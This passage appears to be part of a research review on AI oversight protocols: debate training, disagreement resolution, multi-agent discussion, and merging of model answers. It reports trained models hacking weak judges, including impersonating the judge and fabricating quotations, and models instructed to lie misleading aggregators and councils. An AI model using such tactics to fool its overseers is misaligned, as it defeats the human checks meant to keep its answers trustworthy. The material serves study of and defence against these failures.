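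More importantly, with a critic, the proposer's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Without one, accuracy fell after the peak while the proposer's reward kept rising, which is judge hacking. The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. A developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that stays near its peak is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment. However, some of the stability may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times smaller and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

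The transcripts show how the judge was losing control. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

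Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge choose between two solutions, with no critic. The proposer hacked this judge even faster than it hacked a judge that saw a single solution, and the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. In this preliminary test, then, picking a winner gave no protection by itself. Debate seems to have helped because an opponent had a reason to attack the answer.

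In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction to lie is easier to train away than a deceptive habit built into a model by earlier training.

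### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate can also shift judge hacking from the proposer to the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer messages and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in a post on the study that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They stopped this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, but it may have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default without such restrictions on the players.

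Instructions to be honest did not restrain the critic. One version of these instructions was to confirm right solutions and attack only serious flaws. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned little reward. It learned to point out skipped steps, which was useful, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations from the proposer, and the judge often accepted them as real.

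The critic could have done better. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers as the reward, and the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. A critic rewarded for winning may therefore learn the judge's weaknesses more easily than it learns to explain the truth.

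The DeepMind team accepts some of this. After training, users receive only the proposer's first solution, so the critic matters only for its effect on the proposer. The team compares the critic to a motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case whatever the facts. That reasoning holds only while the proposer and critic are opposed. If both were already misaligned and cooperated to fool the judge, the verdict would carry no useful information. The reasoning also does not apply to a clinic where the doctor relies on the critic's objections to make decisions about a patient.

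Wells and co-authors (2026) ran a similar experiment with a more troubling outcome. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack solutions with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more right answers. Accuracy can rise even when the judge rejects most right answers. If it accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a right solution still receives more reward on average than a wrong one, so training can improve accuracy.

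Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. Wells and co-authors used easier mathematics problems, which their model, Qwen3-30B, could mostly solve before training. Their judge was also close to its best from the start. To leave room for improvement, they limited the model to 768 tokens of reasoning, a few hundred words. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left room to improve at both solving and criticising. They also trained more capable models and updated all of the weights.

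Critique length may matter as much. Wells and co-authors set no comparably tight limit on it, and the DeepMind critic also hacked the judge when its critiques had no length limit. On that reading, both studies show that an unrestricted critic will exploit a weak judge, and they differ in whether the researchers prevented it. Running both setups with the same limit would settle the question, but nobody has done so yet.

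It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring the ones that scored best with the judge. The questions covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, favouring the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. Favouring the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain.

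Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, training with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without one, so they consider it essential to train both sides together. Both results could be right. Picking among 10 or 20 samples puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run, in which a proposer has time to learn which flaws a fixed critic misses.

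Whether a rebuttal helps also seems to depend on the judge and the task. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from letting the proposer reply with the standard judge. With the weakened judge, a reply raised the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the standard judge and no reply. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think helped more.

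## Experiments in which experts converge or answers are merged

An opponent rewarded for finding faults can help a judge, but can also learn to invent them. Cooperative protocols let the stronger systems settle their disagreement, or have a model merge their answers, without an opponent. They rely on all participants to look for the truth.

### Letting the experts settle it

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of convergence as an oversight method. Two expert models first answer a multiple-choice question separately and list their reasoning in four or five steps. To find the crux of their disagreement, each then reads the other's answer and steps, lists every point of conflict, and states which side has the stronger argument on each. Each expert then keeps its answer or switches to the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.

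The exchange stops when the answers match, or after five rounds. If both experts switch in the same round, they trade answers and the dispute continues. A weaker judge then reads both final positions. It is told to look for gaps and inconsistencies instead of relying on subject knowledge, and it is allowed to overrule the experts even when they agree.

One question was about the right intermediate result in a puzzle where the player must make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. GPT-4o answered 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The only route to 24 that GPT-4o offered was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. Solving the puzzle takes some ingenuity, but a weak judge can check whether a solution uses all four numbers.

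Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 620 questions from three collections of expert-level problems (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam). They kept only questions on which the two experts had disagreed without being told to and exactly one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debates, each expert had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In another condition, each expert wrote its arguments without seeing the other's, and the judge read both sets. The table shows average accuracy.

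| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of them. But debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%.

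### Where the accuracy came from

The judge had little effect on the result. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every question set, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Accuracy was therefore nearly equal to the share of cases in which the experts agreed on the right answer.

A small calculation shows when this arrangement beats debate. Let *t* be the share of cases in which the experts agree on the right answer, *w* the share in which they agree on the wrong one, and *d* the share in which they never agree. Suppose the judge accepts every agreement and picks the right side of an open dispute with probability *q*. Accuracy is then *t* + *q*·*d*. In a debate the experts never agree, so accuracy is simply *q*. Disagreement resolution does better when

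*t* / (*t* + *w*) > *q*,

that is, when the experts' agreements are right more often than the judge's verdicts would be. A better judge raises *q* and leaves the left side alone, so the advantage should shrink as judges improve. It did. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger tiers.

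Always following the stronger expert (the best-source strategy) would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. This requires knowing which expert is stronger. A short test on questions with known answers would probably have shown that here, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking each outperformed the other expert in their pair on all three question sets. As with OpenTrust, though, following one expert without question provides no oversight.

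Disagreement resolution did improve accuracy when neither expert was better. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison after discarding questions until each expert was right about 50% of the time. Across the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. This is the study's best evidence that talking helped the experts find the truth and that the method did not simply favor the stronger model.

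### How experts agree on the wrong answer

More than a third of the cases ended in an agreement trap. Disagreement resolution did worst with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored about 38%. Claude's first answers to those questions were right 64% of the time, so the discussion replaced many correct answers with wrong ones.

The researchers counted how often each expert kept or gave up right and wrong answers. Dividing those counts gives the chance that an expert abandoned its answer in a given round:

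| Expert | When its answer was right | When its answer was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether or not it was right. Claude conceded less often but was hardly better at judging when it should. Kimi abandoned wrong answers much more readily than right ones, as the procedure requires, and Kimi's pair did better.

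Jiang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the better pair was better calibrated. They converted high, medium and low confidence into probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25% and measured the squared difference between each probability and the outcome. The experts scored around 0.1 when they ended a round with the right answer and around 0.5 when they ended it with the wrong one. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 and 0.56, so a model can produce this pattern even if it can't tell when its answer is doubtful. GLM-4.6 came very close to those scores, with roughly 0.07 and 0.54. An overseer therefore couldn't have used the experts' stated confidence to spot the traps.

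Instructions made little difference either. On GPQA, telling an expert to seek agreement or to resist it raised or lowered accuracy by about one point. Having an expert pick the most persuasive of two or four draft messages changed accuracy by at most four points.

Jiang and colleagues, who assume broadly honest experts, suggest that a fundamentally dishonest model would do as much damage to debate as to disagreement resolution. Their experiments don't test this claim, which is doubtful because a dishonest expert in disagreement resolution can end the dispute by persuading the other expert, whereas an honest expert in a debate has to keep its answer, so the judge at least learns that someone disagrees.

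### Discussion against a simple vote

With more than two models, discussion usually ends in a vote. In the standard version, which Du and co-authors proposed in 2023, several models, often copies of one, answer a question independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a form in which each model sees its own previous answer and a summary of the others'. After a few rounds, the majority answer wins. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but "discussion" describes it better because no model has to defend a particular answer and there is no judge.

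When models discuss a question and then vote, any gain over a single model could come from the vote alone. To separate the two effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared votes counted before any discussion with votes taken afterward. They used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They tried nine forms of discussion, which differed in who could read whose answers and in whether there were two, three or five rounds.

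| Model | One copy | Best form of discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote scored higher even though the comparison favours discussion by showing the best of its nine attempts in the middle column. Qwen's gap comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best form of discussion 76%. On the other six tasks, the two averages were within a fifth of a point. For Llama, the vote led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded. Overall, discussion seems to have rarely improved on the vote and sometimes done much worse. Longer discussions were no better. When every Qwen copy could read all the others, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested on two of the tasks, did about equally well with and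 without discussion.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each participant treats the others' answers as extra votes. Suppose a participant starts with six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and so gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from participants who are also right 60% of the time. On average, three of these are right and two are wrong, which brings the tally to nine to six, still 60%. A single discussion may drift toward or away from the right answer, but the average across discussions stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies did stay nearly flat from round to round.

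A vote can still make the group more accurate than its members if their errors are independent. But once the copies have read each other's answers, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and the majority's answer may be little better than any single copy's.

The proof assumes that participants count answers and ignore reasons, which limits its relevance to oversight. If one participant can show that an opponent's solution leaves out a 7, the others should move toward the truth more often than away from it. Kimi's behaviour in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggests that some models can do this. So the theory explains why exchanging conclusions adds nothing to a vote, but it has little bearing on exchanging arguments that participants can check.

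Choi and colleagues also tried letting any Qwen copy that reached the right answer keep it, which raised accuracy to as much as 84%. This can't be done in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much accuracy the copies lost by abandoning right answers. In one practical version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the latest majority, and in another, each copy adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both brought accuracy to about 76%, roughly the level of the original vote. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) builds on the same finding by adding the latest majority answer to every participant's prompt. Such measures help when the majority is usually right, and otherwise make an agreement trap more likely.

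One result hinted that variety helps. When the Qwen copies took on roles such as doctor and psychologist, discussion scored 84% on medical questions and the vote scored 82%.

### When one member knows more

Members of real groups of advisers may differ more in ability than copies of one model do. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four models with different strengths. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table shows results on 100 questions from each of five collections. The last column is the accuracy of an ideal selector that picks the right answer whenever any member has it.

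| Questions | Vote only | Discussion and vote | Best single model | Ideal selector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Here discussion beat the vote on every collection, probably because a vote counts weak and strong models' answers equally, while in a discussion the strong models' arguments can change the other models' answers. This explanation fits the results of Choi and colleagues, whose participants were equally able and so had less to gain from each other.

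No team in Pappu and colleagues' experiments beat its best member. They emphasize a shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1%, but that is relative to an ideal selector, which no real protocol can match. Compared with the best single model, the teams did much worse only in mathematics, and the other differences are too small to mean much with 100 questions.

A second experiment shows more clearly how a team can waste expertise. Four small models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and the researchers gave one of them NASA's reasoning about every item. The team's ranking error was about 80% larger than the informed model's. Telling the other members which model was informed made almost no difference. Human teams in similar exercises usually match their expert once they know who it is.

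The transcripts suggest why. In one, the informed model argued against moving a portable heater up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another member called these valid points and proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task and one of the other two tasks, teams did worse the more often their members proposed compromises, and better the more often they deferred. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

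This is averaging in a case where choosing is the recommended strategy under the PAR model, because one adviser is far better and everybody knows which one. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages this averaging, though they did not test this. Averaging also helps by diluting the influence of a member who tries to sabotage the ranking.

### Merging answers to questions with one right answer

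Synthesis does not require the advisers to talk to each other. The usual argument for it is that selection fails whenever every candidate is wrong, while a new answer could combine the sound parts of several flawed ones. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that, on about 1% of all questions, synthesis found the right answer even though every candidate was wrong.

But the model might have solved those questions anyway, without reading the candidates. To test this, Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, had a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters either read four candidate solutions and write a final answer or, as a control, solve the same problem from scratch. The 60 problems came from two mathematics competitions, and the experiment grouped the sets of candidates by how many were right.

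| Right candidates out of four | Synthesis | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all the candidates were wrong, reading them made the model less accurate than starting afresh, so its successes in those cases are no evidence that it combined good parts of bad solutions. In a separate test, the model had to add two numbers, each supplied by a different wrong candidate, and it found the sum 77% of the time. It could combine information in this easy task, but this did not help it on average with real problems.

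Several things may explain the harm. The model wrote about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) with candidates to read and 8,300 without, so it may have done less reasoning of its own. Candidate solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, which suggests that long prompts distract the model regardless of their content. When Farmanfarmaian replaced a candidate's displayed final answer with a different wrong answer, the model became about 7 percentage points more likely to give the substituted answer.

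With two or more right candidates, the vote scored 96.0% and synthesis 88.7%, but the experiment was too small to show which is better. With one right candidate, the vote usually failed because the wrong answers outvoted the right one or tied with it, while synthesis often still gave the right answer. The better method overall depends on how often each case occurs. Taken at face value, the table implies that synthesis would score about 72% and the vote 69% if no candidate were right on 20% of questions, one on 10%, and several on 70%. If the shares were 5%, 5% and 90%, the vote would score 87% and synthesis 84%.

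A judge who always recognised a right answer would score 80% and 95% in these two examples, well above either method. The room for improvement is mostly in better selection, and other experiments support this. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for logic puzzles in which an AI judge assesses the candidates' reasoning. Selecting this way solved seven more puzzles than a majority vote, all with the right answer in the minority. Letting the judge also write its own solution added only one more. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* cites an earlier finding that a synthesised answer is often a copy of one of the candidates, in which case synthesis amounts to selection.

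All of Farmanfarmaian's figures come from one small model without special training in synthesis. Larger models, or models with such training, may gain more from reading other solutions.

### Merging open-ended research

Long reports are better suited to synthesis, because a report can be right in one place and wrong or incomplete in another. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent eight times on each task. Another agent, AggAgent, then looked through the logs of all eight runs, checked the claims from each run against what the research agent had found, and wrote a final answer.

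Lee and colleagues compared AggAgent, which synthesizes an answer from multiple runs, with a version that had to adopt one run's answer unchanged. The two often performed similarly on questions with a short factual answer, since a run tends to be plainly right or plainly wrong. On open-ended research, synthesis did much better. They explain that quality is spread over the runs, so choosing one means giving up what the others did better.

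They also tested simpler methods. The table shows scores averaged over three models for one search task and two open-ended tasks. The open-ended tasks are HealthBench-Hard, which requires detailed replies to medical queries, and ResearchRubrics, which requires research reports.

| | BrowseComp (search) | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most confident run's answer | 60.2 | 10.6 | 39.7 |
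| Merging the eight final answers | 61.8 | 21.3 | 41.0 |
| AggAgent | 63.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |

Merging the final answers without looking at the logs barely helped on ResearchRubrics. Most of AggAgent's gain there came from going back to the evidence, which added less than 6% to the cost of the eight runs. This matters for weak judges, who can often check whether a quoted source contains a claim even if they couldn't write the report themselves.

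Wu and colleagues' research council had no such evidence to consult. Its three models answered from memory, and its analyst and writer saw only text. On 100 long research questions, the merged answers averaged 71.0 points on a scale where an answer that meets every positive requirement scores 100. The best of the three models, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70.5 alone, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the best of the three answers to each question with hindsight would have scored 72.4. Nobody has a selector that perfect, but it would have done better than synthesis even on this kind of task.

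The council showed that a weaker model can merge the work of stronger ones. Grok 4.6, its analyst and writer, scored only 50.2 when it answered the questions alone. Someone with access to Claude Opus 5 would still have gained almost nothing by using the council, which makes five calls per question instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also tracked which points survived merging. The final answer met 99% of the requirements that all three models had met, 86% of those that two had met and 51% of those that only one had met. A point made by only one adviser, which in a clinic could be the warning that rifampicin weakens prednisone, thus had about an even chance of surviving.

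Their examples show that merging can help or hurt. For a question about New Zealand's market for structural steel, the council combined an employment table from one model with another model's method for estimating missing figures, and scored 88, compared with 82 for the best single answer. For a question about insuring investigative journalists in the Balkans, the analyst deliberately left out a ranking of insurers that it considered unsupported. The final answer also hedged on the budget, and scored 57, below all three originals. The scoring rubric called for a ranking and a firm view of the budget. The score does not show whether the other models had good grounds for their confidence, so the caution may not have been a fault.

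### How the scoring rule decides

Galat and Rizoiu (2026) make the role of scoring explicit in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners*. BioASQ is a yearly competition in answering biomedical questions. Some questions call for a yes or no, and others for a list, such as the genes linked to a disease.

Suppose the right list is A and C. One model answers A and B, and another answers B and C. A selector must pick one of these lists, and either one contains only half of the right items. The union of the lists, A, B and C, contains both. In general, no selector can score higher than one that always picks the best available answer, but a merged answer can on some metrics. This is not possible on a yes-or-no question, because merging a yes with a no cannot produce a third answer that is right.

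Whether the union of several lists scores higher than a single list depends on how the metric counts wrong items. Recall is the share of the right items that an answer includes, so adding items can never lower it. Precision is the share of the included items that are right. Suppose the right items are A and C, and one model lists exactly those while another lists A, D and E. The union has full recall, but its precision is 50%, compared with 100% for the first list. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, falls from 1 for the first list to 0.67 for the union.

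Galat and Rizoiu merged lists from three models by this method on 83 questions from the 2025 competition. The union had the highest recall, 0.653 compared with 0.644 for the best single model, GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 had the higher F1, 0.652 compared with 0.619, because the union included more wrong items. The recall comparison covers only single models used for every question. The researchers did not calculate the recall of a perfect selector, which would pick the best model's list for each question.

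Selecting an answer can also fail to improve on the best single model. In an earlier test with a slightly different set of models, an AI judge that picked an answer for each question scored 0.672 on short factual questions, while always using the best single model scored 0.678. Galat and Rizoiu recommend making this comparison before relying on any judge that selects answers, as it takes almost no extra work.

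Both scores are useful in the clinic. When a doctor is deciding which diseases to test for, missing tuberculosis is worse than including an unnecessary candidate, so it makes sense to take the union of the two systems' lists. When the doctor is prescribing, though, every wrong item on the list is a drug the patient takes for no reason.

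## Deceptive participants in systems that merge answers

All the merged answers so far came from models that were meant to answer correctly. If one contributor gives a deceptive answer, the merging model has to detect the deception, because no opponent has an incentive to expose it.

### How a false claim loses its source

Suppose system A's goal is to get the doctor to choose sarcoidosis, and it writes that the negative sputum test has ruled out tuberculosis. System B writes that the test misses many infections. Another model reads both answers as reference material and writes that tests have largely excluded tuberculosis. A further model reads this summary and writes the treatment plan. The doctor sees a plain statement that tuberculosis is unlikely, and can't tell that it came from A alone or that B disputed it. A debate transcript would show both A's claim and B's objection, each labeled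 with its author.

Claims also change as models pass them on, even when every model is honest. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and sent each through a chain of five small models. Each model had to write a "verified" summary for the next, although none had anything to verify it with. When the five models were all different, only 31% of the claims still had the same meaning at the end, and on average 59% of the statements in the final text were unsupported additions. When the chain used the same model five times, 63% of the claims kept their meaning and an average of 31% of the final statements were unsupported additions.

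The researchers then attached a record to each claim with its source, evidence, history and whether anything supported it. In the same-model chains, 97% of the claims now kept their meaning. The format may explain part of the improvement, because the models returned the claim in a fixed field instead of summarising it freely. A record like this lets a reader see that a false claim has no support, but it doesn't remove the claim.

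A check at the end of the chain removes few errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an example in which one model misstates a company's costs and an analyst model then computes a growth rate from the wrong figure. A reviewer who sees only the growth rate can't check the original figure. In the paper's experiments, a final check reduced the share of errors that survived from 60.7% to only 58.4%. Access to the source works much better. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), five merging models repeated a misled model's error almost every time, but never when they also received the source document.

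### One liar in a layered mixture

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies deception in a mixture of agents, a popular design for merging answers. In its three-layer version, three models answer the question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, merges the improved answers into one. Like disagreement resolution, the design assumes that its members are honest.

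AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI grader to compare a system's answers to 805 open-ended requests with answers from GPT-4. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of these comparisons by itself, after a correction for answer length, and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest mixture. When the researchers told one second-layer member to mislead the aggregator, the win rate fell to 37.9%, which erased the benefit of consulting six contributors. In a related test, the win rate fell from 48.3% with no deceptive members in the second layer to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three.

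Merging can turn a lie into a compromise. In one example, members were asked what soil suits a cactus. The honest members recommended a mix that drains well, while the liar recommended clay and silt and cited invented studies. The aggregator called the matter a "topic of ongoing debate", attributed the liar's view to recent research, and suggested a mix with some clay. The reader could not tell that only one member held this view.

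The second test used 500 hard four-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset that many debate experiments also used. The honest members knew the right answer and argued for it, while the aggregator could not see the story. In the most severe case, each member saw only part of the story, and the aggregator was Mixtral 8x22B. Its accuracy was 37.9% without help and 92.8% with an honest mixture, but only 44.3% when one second-layer member argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, the same kind of deception lowered accuracy from 95% to 69%.

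The missing part of the story explains little of this loss. Removing the liar's text raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the aggregator and the type of liar, even though it left the aggregator with less information.

Larger aggregators resisted better when every member could read the whole story:

| Aggregator (Llama 3.1) | No help | No liars | One liar | Three liars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
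| 8B | 32.7% | 98.2% | 71.8% | 23.0% |
| 70B | 46.2% | 97.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| 405B | 45.9% | 99.0% | 91.8% | 43.0% |

When three of the six contributors were deceptive, every aggregator did worse than it would have by guessing from the question alone. Most of the benefit of using a larger aggregator came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the open-ended requests, larger aggregators gave better answers, but a deceptive contributor reduced the quality of their answers about as much as it did for smaller aggregators.

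Lies did more damage when honest members passed them on. With the 70B aggregator, accuracy was 64.2% with three liars in the second layer and 23.2% with all three in the first. The lower figure is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the aggregator read only text from honest members who knew the right answer. Wolf and colleagues explain that both truth and lies spread through the layers. Liars in the second layer had read honest answers, which weakened their deception, but when the liars were in the first layer, the honest members after them had read their lies. When second-layer liars ignored what they had read, they did more harm than liars further from the aggregator.

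### Removing the outlier before merging

The same researchers tested four defences, none of which requires knowing who is lying. They named the paper after the Doge of Venice, who was elected through a process that combined voting with randomly removing electors. Two of the defences use a similar idea.

- **Dropout and vote.** The aggregator answers the question seven times, once for each possible selection of one, two or three second-layer texts. The majority answer wins.
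- **Dropout and cluster.** The aggregator writes the same seven answers. A program sorts them into two groups by similarity of meaning and discards the smaller group, and the aggregator merges the rest.
- **Cluster and filter.** The program sorts the three second-layer texts themselves into two groups and discards the smaller one before the aggregator sees them.
- **Cluster and prompt.** The aggregator sees all three texts and is free to use or ignore a note on how they group.

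The table shows accuracy on the reading task with a divided story and one liar who argued against the right answer.

| | Mixtral aggregator | Llama 70B aggregator |
|---|---:|---:|
| No liar | 93% | 95% |
| One liar, no defence | 44% | 69% |
| Dropout and vote | 61% | 82% |
| Dropout and cluster | 80% | 90% |
| Cluster and filter | 82% | 90% |
| Cluster and prompt | 55% | 77% |

With Mixtral, the deceptive participant lowered the score by about 48 points. Filtering the texts recovered 38 of those points, filtering the seven answers recovered 36, and voting recovered 17. Telling the aggregator about the groups recovered only 11. On the open-ended requests, where a vote is impossible, both filtering methods brought the win rate back to about 50%, slightly above that of the honest mixture.

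The most successful defences therefore add selection to a system that merges answers. Cluster and filter selects which contributions the aggregator may use, and dropout and cluster similarly selects among draft answers. Dropout and vote selects at the end, adopting the answer most of the merged drafts share. Cluster and prompt, which recovered the least, is the only defence that leaves the whole decision to the merging model.

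A calculation shows why a vote helps. Of the seven selections, three contain only honest texts, three mix honest texts with the liar's, and one contains only the liar's text. Suppose the honest selections always lead to the right answer, the liar's text alone always leads to the wrong one, and each mixed selection fails independently with probability *p*. The vote fails only if all three mixed selections fail, which happens with probability *p*³. If *p* is one half, the vote is right 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single merge of all three texts. The measured gain was smaller, probably in part because an honest selection could lack the part of the story that contained the answer.

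Like the truncated mean, these defences work only with an honest majority. If two of the three second-layer members tell the same lie, the filter will probably remove the honest one. The filter also discards one text even when nobody is lying, because it sorts the three texts into two groups. The discarded text could contain a warning that no other member gave, and Wu and colleagues found that merging already tends to lose such points.

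### Liars and conformists in group discussions

Honest members of a discussion can respond to a liar, but the liar can also persuade them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that models often gave up right answers after reading other members' reasoning, and that discussion could lower accuracy even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. Weak models may be especially easy to mislead, since *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found them poor at telling good arguments from bad ones.

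Agreement can also increase without much gain in accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), discussion improved on an initial vote by about one percentage point with two models and had no clear effect with a third. But it also made all three members more likely to agree on the same wrong answer, which can mislead a judge who treats unanimity as evidence.

Members may go along with a majority without being convinced. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that models conform more as the majority grows. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out when a correct minority can still win. Let *c* be the chance that a member who disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the chance that this member then also adopts that answer privately. Let *γ* be the net rate at which open disagreement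 moves members from wrong answers to right ones. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the correct minority grows only when

*c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

For example, if *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3, members must hide their disagreement less than 40% of the time. In experiments with nine models, the further the rate of hidden disagreement rose above this threshold, the less discussion improved on a simple vote. Telling members to value cohesion made them hide more, and forcing them to always follow the majority nearly eliminated the gain. Models that reasoned before answering hid their disagreement less often but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and switching off their reasoning increased the gain from discussion.

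Mansuri and colleagues model only honest members, but their result suggests that a liar could do well just by making a wrong answer look popular, because conforming members would then repeat it.

Deceptive participants sometimes prevent agreement without corrupting the answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of eight honest members and one to four deceptive ones often failed to agree but rarely settled on a corrupted result. A deadlock is at least visible to an overseer, unlike a false consensus. However, the experiments tested only one deceptive strategy, and a liar who wants a particular answer to win may choose a different one.

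### Selection and merging against the same liars

Two studies from 2026 come close to comparing selection and merging under deception. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) formed councils of three models and told one or two members to argue for a wrong answer without revealing it. They then used several methods to reach a final answer from the same discussions. The table compares a vote on the members' opening answers, a synthesis by a stronger model that read their arguments, and a vote weighted by each member's past record.

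| Questions and method | No liars | One liar | Two liars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True-or-false claims: vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| True-or-false claims: synthesis | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| True-or-false claims: weighted vote | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Medical research: vote | 61.9% | 44.2% | 20.9% |
| Medical research: synthesis | 60.7% | 38.0% | 22.7% |
| Medical research: weighted vote | 60.4% | 74.4% | 84.0% |

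Neither the plain vote nor synthesis was consistently safer. With one liar, the two did about equally badly on the true-or-false claims, and synthesis lost more on the medical questions. With two liars, synthesis did better on the claims, probably because it could use the honest member's argument, while the vote counted two answers against one. On a third set, of general-knowledge questions, synthesis did much better than the vote against liars. But synthesis scored higher with one liar (73.3%) than with none (64.0%), which makes that comparison hard to trust. The score without liars also depended on how the researchers extracted answers from the text.

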